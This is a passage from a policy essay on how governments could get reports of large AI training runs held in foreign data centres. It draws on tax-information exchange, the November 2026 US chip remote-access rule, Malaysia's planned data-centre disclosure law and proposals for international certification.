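A report on a bank account has an obvious recipient, the country where the account's owner pays tax. By the same rule, Malaysia would report the training run to France, the developer's home country. But if the developer came from a country that made no inquiries, the report would go to a government that didn't intend to act on it. Other governments that feared a dangerous model would learn nothing unless the agreement also entitled them to the report.

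Many of the ways around the CRS have an equivalent in computing. The evidence in this table comes from Parrinello, except for the figure on American deposits.

| Way around the CRS | Evidence | Equivalent in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Move money to a country outside the exchange | Foreign deposits in the United States rose by about $55 billion | Rent chips in a country that does not report |
| Buy assets that the rules do not cover | About 9% of the money that left havens from 2013 to 2016 went into British property | Retrain an existing model with too little compute to trigger a report |
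| Present a shell company as an active business, whose owners banks need not report | Banks start from the customer's own description of the company | Describe a training run as inference |
| Acquire citizenship of another country | Haven deposits from countries that sell citizenship rose by about 50% | Rent through a subsidiary in another country |

Governments have been slow to close these gaps. They expect to start exchanging data on property in 2028, more than a decade after investors began using it to avoid the CRS. Only 50 countries had committed to doing so by January 2026. A gap that lasted as long could make a computing agreement useless, because developers are quickly reducing the compute they need for a given level of performance.

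The tax and AI cases differ most in what the powerful countries want. In 2009, G20 governments had large deficits, could expect more tax revenue from the information, and gave up few secrets of their own by demanding it. A reciprocal exchange about training runs would require the United States and China to reveal what their own developers were doing, including work with military value. Each would like to see the other's runs, but that is a weaker reason to join than the prospect of extra revenue, and they would give up much more by joining.

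The CRS achieved a good deal without the United States. An exchange about training runs that also left out the United States would miss most of the world's AI computing, though it could still cover runs in third countries such as Malaysia. Under FATCA, the United States gets information from other countries without giving as much in return. If it used access to its chips as leverage for a similar arrangement, host countries might report to Washington while France and other governments learned only what Washington decided to pass on.

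## What has control over chips led host countries to disclose?

The United States began to use its chips in much this way on 19 November 2026, when a new export rule took effect. Companies that sell advanced chips must now find out who rents computing power from data centres abroad. Before licensing more chips for some host countries, American officials will also consider how well those countries cooperate.

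The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Department of Commerce agency that administers export controls. The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies from China and other "countries of concern" to train advanced AI models on American chips.

The rule targets the rentals that American law had seemed to allow in countries such as Malaysia. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as demand in China fell. The interim rule already applies, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027, and the bureau may still change it.

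### Sellers must ask who the tenants are

A company now needs an American licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre gives certain customers access to more than 12 million TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is the American measure of a chip's computing power, and the threshold applies to the combined total for all the chips a customer can access. These customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or one of 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

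The rule depends on what the seller knows, so a seller that wants to show it didn't know must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in the listed places owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the bureau presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale. A Malaysian operator that withholds its tenants' names could therefore find it hard to buy chips.

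The rule also covers middlemen. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that it applies to a customer from an unlisted country that trains or helps to train a model for a Chinese company, or supplies one to it.

The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later starts giving Chinese companies this much computing power, it needs the bureau's permission, even for chips it bought years earlier. Data centres that were already supplying them with a "significant volume" of computing have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the rule doesn't define "significant volume", but it may be reasonable to assume the phrase includes anything above 12 million TPP.

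As with FATCA, the pressure falls directly on private companies. Because the rule applies worldwide, a Chinese customer gains nothing by moving from Malaysia to a country that requires less disclosure. The last host country to share information would therefore win little business from its rivals by holding out, at least among Chinese tenants using American chips.

The rule has a gap that also resembles the tax case. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. This rule wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting 32,000 chips in Texas.

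The bureau also claims that much of this renting was already illegal. A 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent abroad "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and the bureau now reads this as covering any data centre where such companies use more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, calls the bureau's statements about past rentals "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia may have expected this reading, as The Vanguard USA relays a Financial Times report that the company had told its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49% of new business.

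### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is its top speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. A total of 12 million TPP is therefore about 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* does the same calculation for other hardware.

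| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

With the usual assumption of 40% utilisation, 758 H100s could do this much training in a year (31.5 million seconds):

758 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

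That is almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for notification. With 8-bit numbers, the chips could reach it in a little over six months. Their TPP would stay the same, because the formula multiplies speed by bit length, and the shorter bit length cancels out the higher speed.

The American limit applies to computing power, not total computation, so a customer that stays just below it can train for as long as it likes. A Chinese company with 750 H100s could match the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in about five months, but would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies train good models abroad, but not keep up with the largest runs.

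The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work over a network, even if they are far apart. An operator therefore can't get around the limit by spreading one customer's chips over several linked sites. But a Chinese company may stay within the rule if it rents 700 chips from each of three unrelated operators and uses them for separate models.

### A record of customers

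None of this produces a list of training runs. In the invented case, the French company rents 32,000 H100s, about 42 times the limit. The American operator checks who owns the company and finds only French shareholders. The rule then doesn't require the operator to ask how much training compute the run will use or when it will start, and nobody has to report the run to the US or Malaysian government.

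If a Chinese group owned the French company, the operator would need a licence to rent it even 800 chips, whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. The rule exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. To use that exemption, the company has to file information with the bureau about what the computing is for.

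The rule comes closest to covering a training run when a customer works for somebody else. Suppose the French company plans to supply its finished model to a firm in Shanghai. The operator might then need a licence for the whole order, so it has reason to ask the French company who will receive the model. The answer would be useful to any government that wants to know about large runs, but the operator would keep it in its own files or show it to the chip seller, and Malaysia would have to ask for it separately.

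### Five countries and one favoured partner

Under the second part of the rule, advanced chips now need a licence to enter Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, countries that the bureau considers more likely than usual to let chips through to China. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to this group.

The bureau decides each case individually. According to the National Law Review (2026), it considers American national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the host country's export controls, and the country's coordination with the bureau on enforcement. The last two factors give a host government a reason to cooperate, because its record can affect whether local operators get chips.

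American companies don't need these licences, even for chips in Malaysia, and neither do subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is American. In return, the supplier must send the bureau a monthly report on each shipment, listing the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the number of units and the date.

In the invented case, if Nvidia shipped the 32,000 H100s after the rule took effect, the bureau would learn within weeks that an American cloud company had received them in Malaysia. It probably wouldn't learn about the French company, which might rent the chips a year later. Chips already in Malaysia when the rule took effect would not appear in these reports.

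The exemption also gives American operators an advantage over their local competitors. Analysts quoted by The Business Times expect Malaysia's data-centre industry to move further towards American companies as a result. A Malaysian operator has to wait for a decision that depends partly on how Washington rates the Malaysian government, so it has much more reason than an American operator to want that government to cooperate.

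A host country that doesn't cooperate risks more than a refused licence. The bureau says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. Possible consequences include import restrictions, stricter licensing, a lower status in the export control system and the blacklisting of companies. Import restrictions could hurt industries that have nothing to do with data centres.

The United Arab Emirates has much better terms. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security let the Emirati government and approved companies obtain advanced chips without a licence, according to the abstract of its rule (2026). Other buyers in the country need a licence, which the bureau will normally grant. The limit on serving Chinese companies applies there too, since it covers all data centres outside the United States.

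The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export chips to any destination, but exempted 18 allies and capped the total that many other countries could easily get. Companies could have applied for approval to build data centres abroad if they met certain conditions and reported to the bureau. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

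The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer in most countries 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. The rule limited the number of chips in a country, so it would mainly have given a government such as Malaysia's a reason to argue for a higher cap. The November rule gives Malaysia a reason to find out who uses the chips.

### What Malaysia has announced

Malaysia took its first step almost certainly in July 2025, more than a year before the American rule. Its trade ministry began requiring companies to get a permit to export, transit or transship high-performance American AI chips. The Straits Times dates this to July 2026, but The Jakarta Post's version of the same report, *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), gives July 2025. A news report of 12 November, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips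 use* (2026), also dates the controls to the previous year and attributes them to pressure from Washington.

A permit system creates a record of chips that leave the country legally. It doesn't show which chips are there or who rents them.

On 12 November 2026, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani announced that Malaysia would go further and require data centres by law to disclose information about their operations. Applicants for new data centres would have to state the operator, the location and the number of AI chips they planned to bring in. Data centres would also have to report their electricity use, though electricity use alone is a poor guide to the number of chips inside.

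Johari did not say whether operators would have to report each chip's model and serial number, or whether officials would inspect the sites. The figures would be hard to interpret without the chip models, since 10,000 B300s have more than three times the TPP of 10,000 H100s. Serial numbers would help inspectors notice if an operator had sold some chips and was presenting others in their place.

He also offered to help the United States check where chips had gone. American officials could ask the Malaysian government at any time, and it could tell them where the data centres using the chips were, according to Malaysiakini's Chinese-language report of the same day. Like the early tax treaties, the offer covers only specific requests.

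The bureau announced its rule on 15 November, three days after Johari's announcement, so the published rule cannot have prompted Malaysia's plan. Malaysia may have expected something like it, because lawyers had long been waiting for the rule. The country was also under renewed scrutiny over chips reaching China, partly because of a scandal involving Nvidia. General American pressure is a more plausible explanation for the plan than this rule.

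On 18 November, Johari said data centres should comply with the American restrictions, and promised to inform all 117 approved projects once the US government had officially explained the requirements. By 24 November, he had narrowed the disclosure plan so that data centres would have to declare only chips subject to American export controls.

The narrower requirement is less work for operators, but Malaysia would collect the information Washington wants, not a full inventory of AI chips in the country. Malaysia might leave out some Chinese chips, depending on how it decides which chips American law controls. A government that wanted to know about large training runs would want to count all AI chips.

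Johari said that under the new requirements his ministry would continually collect the customer information it still lacked. Royce Tan, the MBSB Research analyst, recommended giving operators a secure, confidential way to report, so that the authorities could identify the affected sites without exposing business secrets.

Malaysia's Digital Ministry expects to present the bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. Operators serving Chinese companies have to apply for American licences by mid-February, so the American government will probably learn who many of these customers are before Malaysia has a law requiring operators to name them.

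### The Megaspeed case

Malaysia has moved faster when the United States has named a company. Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore, with a Malaysian subsidiary called Speedmatrix. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed helped get Nvidia chips to Chinese users in breach of export controls. The company denies the allegations.

On 12 November, Johari said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. He said he couldn't see which law the company might have broken if it had bought the chips for its own data centres. Six days later, CNA reported that Malaysia was investigating the company. On 24 November, the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist. Mustaffa reported that Malaysia's trade ministry had arranged for the country's data centres to be told not to house these companies, rent them space or provide services to them.

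American pressure probably explains much of this change, although new evidence may also have played a part. Johari said on 18 November that he had still seen no documents showing that tenants had traded or re-exported the chips. He wanted to know who had shipped them and to see the customs declarations before accusing anybody.

Because of the export blacklist, Malaysian operators now know which seven companies to turn away, and the government can ask whether they have done so. But if the companies were training models in Malaysia, turning them away would not reveal what they had trained.

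### Singapore and the Emirates

As far as is known, Singapore has relied more on criminal investigations than on a new disclosure law. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers would end up. The servers had gone to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed.

| | Malaysia | Singapore | United Arab Emirates |
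|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who need no American licence | American companies | American companies | The government and approved companies |
| Review of other applications | Case by case | Case by case | Normally approved |
| What the host has done | Permits for re-exports, planned disclosure law, notice not to serve Megaspeed | Prosecutions and investigations | Cut AI ties with China, promised effective export controls |

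Singapore is on the list of five countries despite its prosecutions. The prosecutions could still help its companies get licences, because the bureau considers a country's cooperation on enforcement. The rule has been in force for only a few weeks, so it is too early to know whether they will.

The Emirates' promise to protect American technology was only one of several American reasons for the better terms, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm. The others included the country's status as a major defence partner, its role in a recent American military operation and its close commercial ties with the United States. The case therefore doesn't prove that cooperation leads to better terms. Malaysia could copy the Emirates' export controls, but it would find the defence relationship much harder to copy.

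Washington's approvals also concern which companies receive the chips, and not what developers train on them.

### What Malaysia needs from Washington

Malaysia's officials can't detect a missing chip unless someone has told them it arrived. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, Johari said on 18 November that the United States should carry out its own checks on buyers and tell Malaysia which companies intended to import chips, so that the authorities could monitor the chips' use. On 1 December, he asked for the list of importers.

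The request is reasonable because the US government now collects much of this information. Suppliers' monthly reports cover new shipments to American companies, and licence applications cover shipments to most other companies. Malaysia's own customs records may not identify the chips inside a server or the ultimate parent of the company that ordered it.

An invented example shows why both countries need both lists. Suppose American suppliers report that they shipped 40,000 H100s to Malaysia in one year, while Malaysian data centres declare 37,000 new ones. The missing 3,000 are almost four times the American limit. A government with only one of the lists would see no sign of trouble, because the deliveries were legal and the gap appears only when somebody compares the two. Only Malaysia can easily send officials to the data centres to find the reason for the gap.

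The gap might have an innocent explanation, such as chips still in a warehouse or an operator reporting them a month late. So the two governments would also have to agree on dates and product names before comparing figures, much as tax authorities needed a common format for bank accounts.

The supplier reports go to the bureau, and Malaysia would see them only if Washington decided to share them. The United States has reason to hesitate because the reports reveal how many chips each of its companies has and where. But Washington could at first leave out the customers' names and give Malaysia only the number of each type of chip and the name of the company that imported them.

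The same list would help Malaysia find training runs that have no connection to China. If Malaysia knew that one company had received 32,000 H100s at a single site, it could ask who was using them. It would then learn about the French company, even though the American rule isn't aimed specifically at French customers.

### Would hosts turn to Chinese chips?

This kind of pressure works only while hosts have no good alternative to American chips. Critics worry that strict conditions will push them towards Chinese suppliers, which may ask fewer questions about customers. Malaysia has already shown some interest. In May 2025, a deputy minister announced a national AI project using chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but her office soon withdrew the remarks.

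Since the November rule, however, analysts have expected Malaysian data centres to depend more on American operators, at least in the short term. Adam Bin Mohamed Rahim of RHB, a Malaysian bank, told The Business Times that cloud providers might buy chips from more than one supplier in future. He didn't say that the additional suppliers would be Chinese, and the chips could just as well come from AMD, another American company covered by the same rule.

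China also has a large domestic market for its chips. If it began exporting enough of them to train the largest models, the objection would become much stronger. Malaysia could prepare for this by requiring operators to declare all advanced AI chips, whoever made them. Under its present plan, it would lose track of computing power as soon as an operator switched to chips outside American control.

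### Rivalry or safety?

A second objection is that the rule serves America's rivalry with China more than it serves safety. This is clearly true of the rule as written. The bureau wants to restrict Chinese companies' computing power, and it doesn't ask whether an American or French developer has tested its model. A host could meet every American condition and still know nothing about a dangerous training run by a company from an unlisted country.

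The American position on China is not entirely consistent either. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security started to consider some chip exports to China case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The policy covers lower-performance chips, so it doesn't directly contradict the new limit. But a Malaysian operator may wonder why it should turn away a Chinese customer when an American company can apply to sell chips to the same customer in China.

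The rule could still help with safety, because it makes data centres keep better records. An operator that has to know who owns each large customer can also record the dates of the rental and the number of chips. Asking about training as well would take little extra work. Malaysia could require that question under its own law for every large customer, including American ones.

Such a law would be more credible to other countries than a copy of the American rule. France has little reason to trust a system that looks only for Chinese owners, and China has even less. If Malaysia asked everyone the same questions, it could offer the answers to several governments and present this as a safety measure. But it would also have to ask American operators for information that Washington has not requested, and it may be reluctant to do so while it depends on Washington for chips.

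### What if the chips may stop coming anyway?

Host countries also have to judge whether cooperation will protect their supply of chips. On 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, President Trump's remarks about overseas data centres suggested that the United States might withdraw access regardless of what hosts did. No policy had followed when news outlets reported the remarks, but a government deciding whether to write a disclosure law would have to take them into account.

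American policy has also changed often. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months before the next administration dropped it, and it formally ended 18 months later. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue it.

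WilmerHale also questions whether the bureau has the legal power to control computer rentals. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought the law needed to change. A company could use this history to challenge the rule in court. If it won, a host might have driven away its Chinese tenants unnecessarily.

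The worked example about three host countries shows how much this uncertainty matters. The first country to share information gives up 13, and losing its chip supply would cost it 60. The earlier calculation assumed that a host that shares is safe from a cut-off. If it isn't, what counts is how much sharing lowers the risk:

(chance of cut-off if it refuses − chance if it shares) × 60 > 13

Suppose a host has a 50% chance of losing its chips if it refuses to share and a 10% chance if it shares. Sharing then avoids an expected loss of 24, well above the 13 it gives up by sharing. If remarks from Washington convince the host that it faces a 35% chance of losing its chips even if it shares, sharing avoids an expected loss of only 9. The host would then do better to keep its tenants and share nothing, even though the threat against hosts that refuse has not changed.

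## What could host countries be offered, and what do they fear?

A host that expects to lose its chips whatever it does has little reason to give in to a threat. Governments that want its records could instead offer it a benefit, which they would withdraw if the reports stopped. In the worked example, the first country to share gives up 13, so the benefit would have to be worth more than that. It would also have to be something the host couldn't easily get without joining.

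### Chips, computing and models

The most valuable offer to Malaysia would probably be an assured supply of chips, which only the United States can offer on a large scale. The licence exemption that the Emirates got in July 2026 comes closest, although it wasn't a reward for reporting training runs. The United States could promise a host that reports its training runs a set number of chips each year for a fixed term, and approve the licences automatically as long as the reports kept arriving. A data centre needs new chips every three to six years, so a one-year promise might expire before the host needed it. Even a five-year promise would depend on the next administration keeping it.

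A host could also receive a share of the computing capacity. Brazil already asks companies in its Redata scheme to make 10% of their capacity available to the Brazilian market. If Malaysia had the same rule, the French company would make 3,200 of its 32,000 H100s available, enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Giving that time away would cost the operator about $14 million in rent at $2 per chip-hour. If Malaysian users instead got priority access at the normal price, the operator would lose much less.

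A share of the models is harder to arrange. The French company's parameters are its main asset, and it would rather rent chips elsewhere than leave a copy in Malaysia. A copy would also lose value quickly, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a model running in a local data centre falls behind without continued access to its provider. Cheap access to the current version would therefore be worth more to Malaysia than an old model's parameters, and the company would accept it more readily.

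### Warnings, help and a vote

Members could promise each other warnings about dangerous models. These are easy to send, but setting up the arrangements can be slow even when both sides want them. American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for serious AI incidents in September 2026. It was still not operating in mid-November, and the two governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which draws on Reuters.

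Warnings are also a poor reward for joining, because governments often have their own reasons to send them to everyone. Members can more easily keep the results of model tests among themselves. Malaysia, unlike Singapore, does not belong to the network of government testing institutes. If it got early results in return for sharing its records, its ministries could decide which models to allow in hospitals or power companies before those models went on sale.

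Technical help has a good precedent in aviation. After the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there. France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an international body could go further and monitor AI companies for any state that asked. The state would still impose the penalties, but it would save the cost of building its own technical agency, and foreign governments might trust the results more. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, observed that people likewise have less confidence in a lift inspection done by the building's owner.

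Hosts could also ask for a vote on the rules. The IAEA guarantees board seats to the ten countries most advanced in atomic technology. A similar AI rule would favour the countries with the best developers. A rule for hosts could instead reserve seats for the countries with the most computing capacity on their soil, whoever owns it. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. An AI body could have equal chambers for home states, host states and all other countries. But dividing the votes more evenly would give the United States less reason to join.

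### Certifying countries

Access to other countries' markets is the main benefit in the scheme that Trager and colleagues propose. It would work as follows:

1. A group of states founds an International AI Organization, which agrees minimum standards with regulators and companies.
2. Each member writes the standards into its own law. The law might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 AI chips.
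3. The organisation examines each country's laws and whether officials enforce them. It certifies the country, not individual companies.
4. Members ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries. They may also stop exporting AI chips to those countries.
5. After a transition period, these bans become a condition of certification, so a member that goes on trading freely with uncertified countries can lose its own certificate.

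The fifth step is optional, but it deals with a common weakness of sanctions. Normally some government has to find the political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and each would prefer that another did it. If the bans are already in every member's law, governments have to make an effort to avoid enforcing them.

The data-centre licence is the part closest to a report on a training run. Operators would have to account for every AI chip they had bought, refuse unlicensed customers, and report when a customer was training one of the most advanced models. In the invented case, the American operator would tell Malaysia about the French company's run. But the reports would stay with Malaysia's regulator, because the organisation would mainly examine how each country regulates. From the certificate, France would learn that Malaysia requires the right reports from its operators,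 but not what the reports contain. Members that wanted to see the reports would have to add an exchange of them to the standards.

Without a certificate, Malaysia would be a bad place to train a model for sale in Europe. In the worked example, the last host to hold out earns 120 by refusing while the other two countries share, and 95 by joining them. Under an import ban, it would lose its income from developers who sell in certified countries. If that were more than about 21% of the 120 (25 ÷ 120), the host would do better to join, even if nobody threatened its chip supply.

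Aviation partly works this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet ICAO's standards, and it can bar their airlines if they don't. Trager and colleagues also cite a study finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended effects. But the import ban would be harder to enforce, because officials can see which country an aircraft comes from but can't tell from a model where a company trained it. Unless somebody could check operators' records, officials would have to trust what the developer told them. Like the EU's notification rule, the ban would also miss models kept for internal use.

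The scheme would also be hard to launch. Governments would have to agree to restrict their own trade from the start, and if one of the largest markets later left, others might follow. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the proposal, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major countries could start it and their trade rules would then draw in the rest.

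### Pax Silica

The United States already leads a group, Pax Silica, that includes many host countries. It launched the group in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and chips to data centres. By June 2026, the members included Finland, India, Norway, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean notes that critics find the group unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

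On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to A News, a Turkish outlet, the US official in charge expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign a week later. Malaysia was in neither group.

The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), does not require the signatories to share information about training runs or anything else. They reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies on sensitive technology, which could include helping to trace smuggled chips. They also want to prevent the unauthorised exposure of data from important digital systems. A report required by law would be authorised, but the passage shows that the signatories were thinking about protecting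 data from disclosure.

Membership does not guarantee chips either. In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, members promise that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. Singapore signed that text in 2025. On the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the US government announced that advanced chips would need a licence to enter the country. The Emirates attended the founding meeting without signing, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, yet they now have better terms than Singapore. A host comparing the two countries could conclude that membership matters less than other ties with Washington.

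Pax Silica could still become a place to negotiate an exchange. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that members have proposed five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of AI, and discussed what the groups could deliver within six months. The security group could agree on a short form for reporting large training runs, and the supply-chain group could link that reporting to chip deliveries, though nothing published so far indicates that either will.

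### A model of their own

Countries that dislike depending on American companies could train a model together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and some computing capacity but cannot on their own keep up with the United States and China. Members would pool chips, money, data and staff. In return, they would get guaranteed, cheap access to the resulting models, and those that contributed more might get larger rights. One precedent is CERN, the European physics laboratory.

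The argument for pooling rests on how the costs of training and inference differ. Inference costs grow with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own, but training costs the same however many people use the model. The Blueprint projects that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. Ten equal partners would each pay $660 million for the 2028 run, but they would also need a computing cluster, which the Blueprint projects would cost more than $20 billion.

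This would solve the reporting problem for the partners' own runs. If Malaysia were a member and the partnership trained a model in Johor, every member would know the run's size and purpose because each had helped pay for it. But the French company's private run would be as hard to see as before.

The offer would also suit some hosts better than others. Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to avoid computers owned by foreign companies, so Malaysia could contribute little through its American-run data centres. By their October 2025 figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in known clusters, enough for two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. The plan relies on further growth, including five European sites with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that construction of these sites had not begun.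 Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that most of the chips would have to come from American companies. The partnership would therefore not free its members from American export rules.

### Tenants and their contracts

Even a generous offer may not persuade a host that expects tenants to leave as soon as it starts reporting. Joint entry into force, where each host signs but none has to report until enough others have signed, addresses this fear better than money does. The Montreal Protocol, for example, took effect only once 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls had ratified it.

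It is difficult to decide what share of the hosts must sign before the agreement takes effect. If every host has to sign, any one of them can block the agreement or demand large concessions. A two-thirds threshold prevents that, but with three equal hosts the agreement would start with two members, and the third would be free to take their tenants. Negotiators could combine the lower threshold with an import ban or a chip restriction against countries outside the agreement, but this would bring back the enforcement burden of the certification scheme.

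Contracts are a smaller problem. Most Malaysian operators have promised their clients confidentiality, but such contracts usually allow disclosures that the law requires. A statute would therefore protect an operator that shared information, but an informal request from a ministry would not. The exception might not cover Malaysia passing the record to France, so the law should name the foreign recipients or set conditions for choosing them. To avoid disputes, Malaysia could apply the reporting duty only to new contracts, but a tenant with a five-year contract could then keep training unreported until the contract expired.

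### Spies and central records

Hosts and their tenants also fear that other governments will use the reports to steal secrets. Trager and colleagues point out that some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. They propose leaving the inspection of companies to national regulators, so that the international body never sees how a model works. Governments that exchange run reports can protect secrets by making the data less detailed or sending it late.

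Delaying a report makes it less useful to military planners, but also to everyone else. If Malaysia reported the French company's run 60 days after it began, other governments would have a month to ask questions before the run ended. If it waited six months, the model might already be on sale. Sending coarse data early is usually the better compromise, since the developer's name and the amount of computing to the nearest power of ten are enough to start an inquiry.

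A neutral body could also hold the records. Home states would send it developers' declarations, and hosts would send it operators' figures. It would compare them and alert the governments concerned only when they differed by more than, say, a factor of two. France would not see Malaysia's customer records, and Malaysia would not see France's file on the developer. The body could also detect a run divided among four countries, because it would have the records from all four.

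But a single store of records would be an attractive target for spies, and governments would have to trust its staff. The IAEA faced this problem when it began to use member states' intelligence after secret nuclear sites were discovered in Iraq in the 1990s. It had staff sign nondisclosure agreements, limited access to a few people and punished breaches. Governments could also brief the director general privately. Trager and colleagues cite research that found these measures led states to share more with the agency, but they still expect the most advanced countries to withhold some information.

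### Another country's law

Under the American chip rule, a Malaysian operator's supply of chips already depends on how American officials judge its customer checks. A host may see a reporting agreement as extending that dependence. Trager and colleagues mention that a leading state could monitor companies abroad itself, but warn that this would be controversial and could make the international certificate less desirable.

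Under a certification scheme, Malaysia would pass its own law, and its own officials would collect the reports. The international body would judge only whether the law met the standard and worked in practice. This protects the host's sovereignty but makes the results uneven, because a government can pass a good law and then neglect it. The FATF therefore assesses both the law and its effects. The share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell.

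### Rules that favour those ahead

Some hosts want to become developers, and they may suspect that the leading countries are writing rules to keep them behind. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives them reason to, because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and requires inspections only of the others. India has never joined it. An AI agreement that capped training runs at today's level would leave existing models in place and stop newcomers from matching them.

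A duty to report does much less of this, because it doesn't limit what anyone may train. Hosts could also insist that the threshold be the same for every country and that members review it regularly. But hosts would still depend on the leading countries' knowledge. Trager and colleagues consider a procedure in which a state recommends a safety standard without disclosing the technical reason for it, to protect its secrets. Malaysia would then have to take the recommendation on trust or reject a warning that might be correct. If the leading countries explained everything, they might spread the dangerous methods they were trying to control.

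Hosts also object to great powers that ask for reports but give none. Under a reciprocal rule, a government could see other countries' entries only if it reported the training runs on its own soil. To see Malaysia's register, the United States would have to report large runs in Texas. The rule is fair, but Malaysia would be trying to impose it on the country that licenses its chips. Malaysia might have to settle for two levels of access, giving the United States the customer checks that the chip rule requires and sharing its full register only with members that report their own runs.

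### A scheme without the United States or China

If Washington refused those terms, the remaining countries could go ahead without it. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75% and China's at 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. Epoch AI's later estimates leave them about 18%. A scheme limited to these countries would miss most large runs, though it would include those that American or Chinese companies carried out in member countries.

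Leaving American data centres outside the agreement would also give tenants somewhere else to go. In the worked example, a joint agreement reduces what each host gives up from 13 to 5 because tenants have no alternative. If they could move to American data centres, the figure could stay close to 13. At present, the shortage of chips and power would keep many of them from moving.

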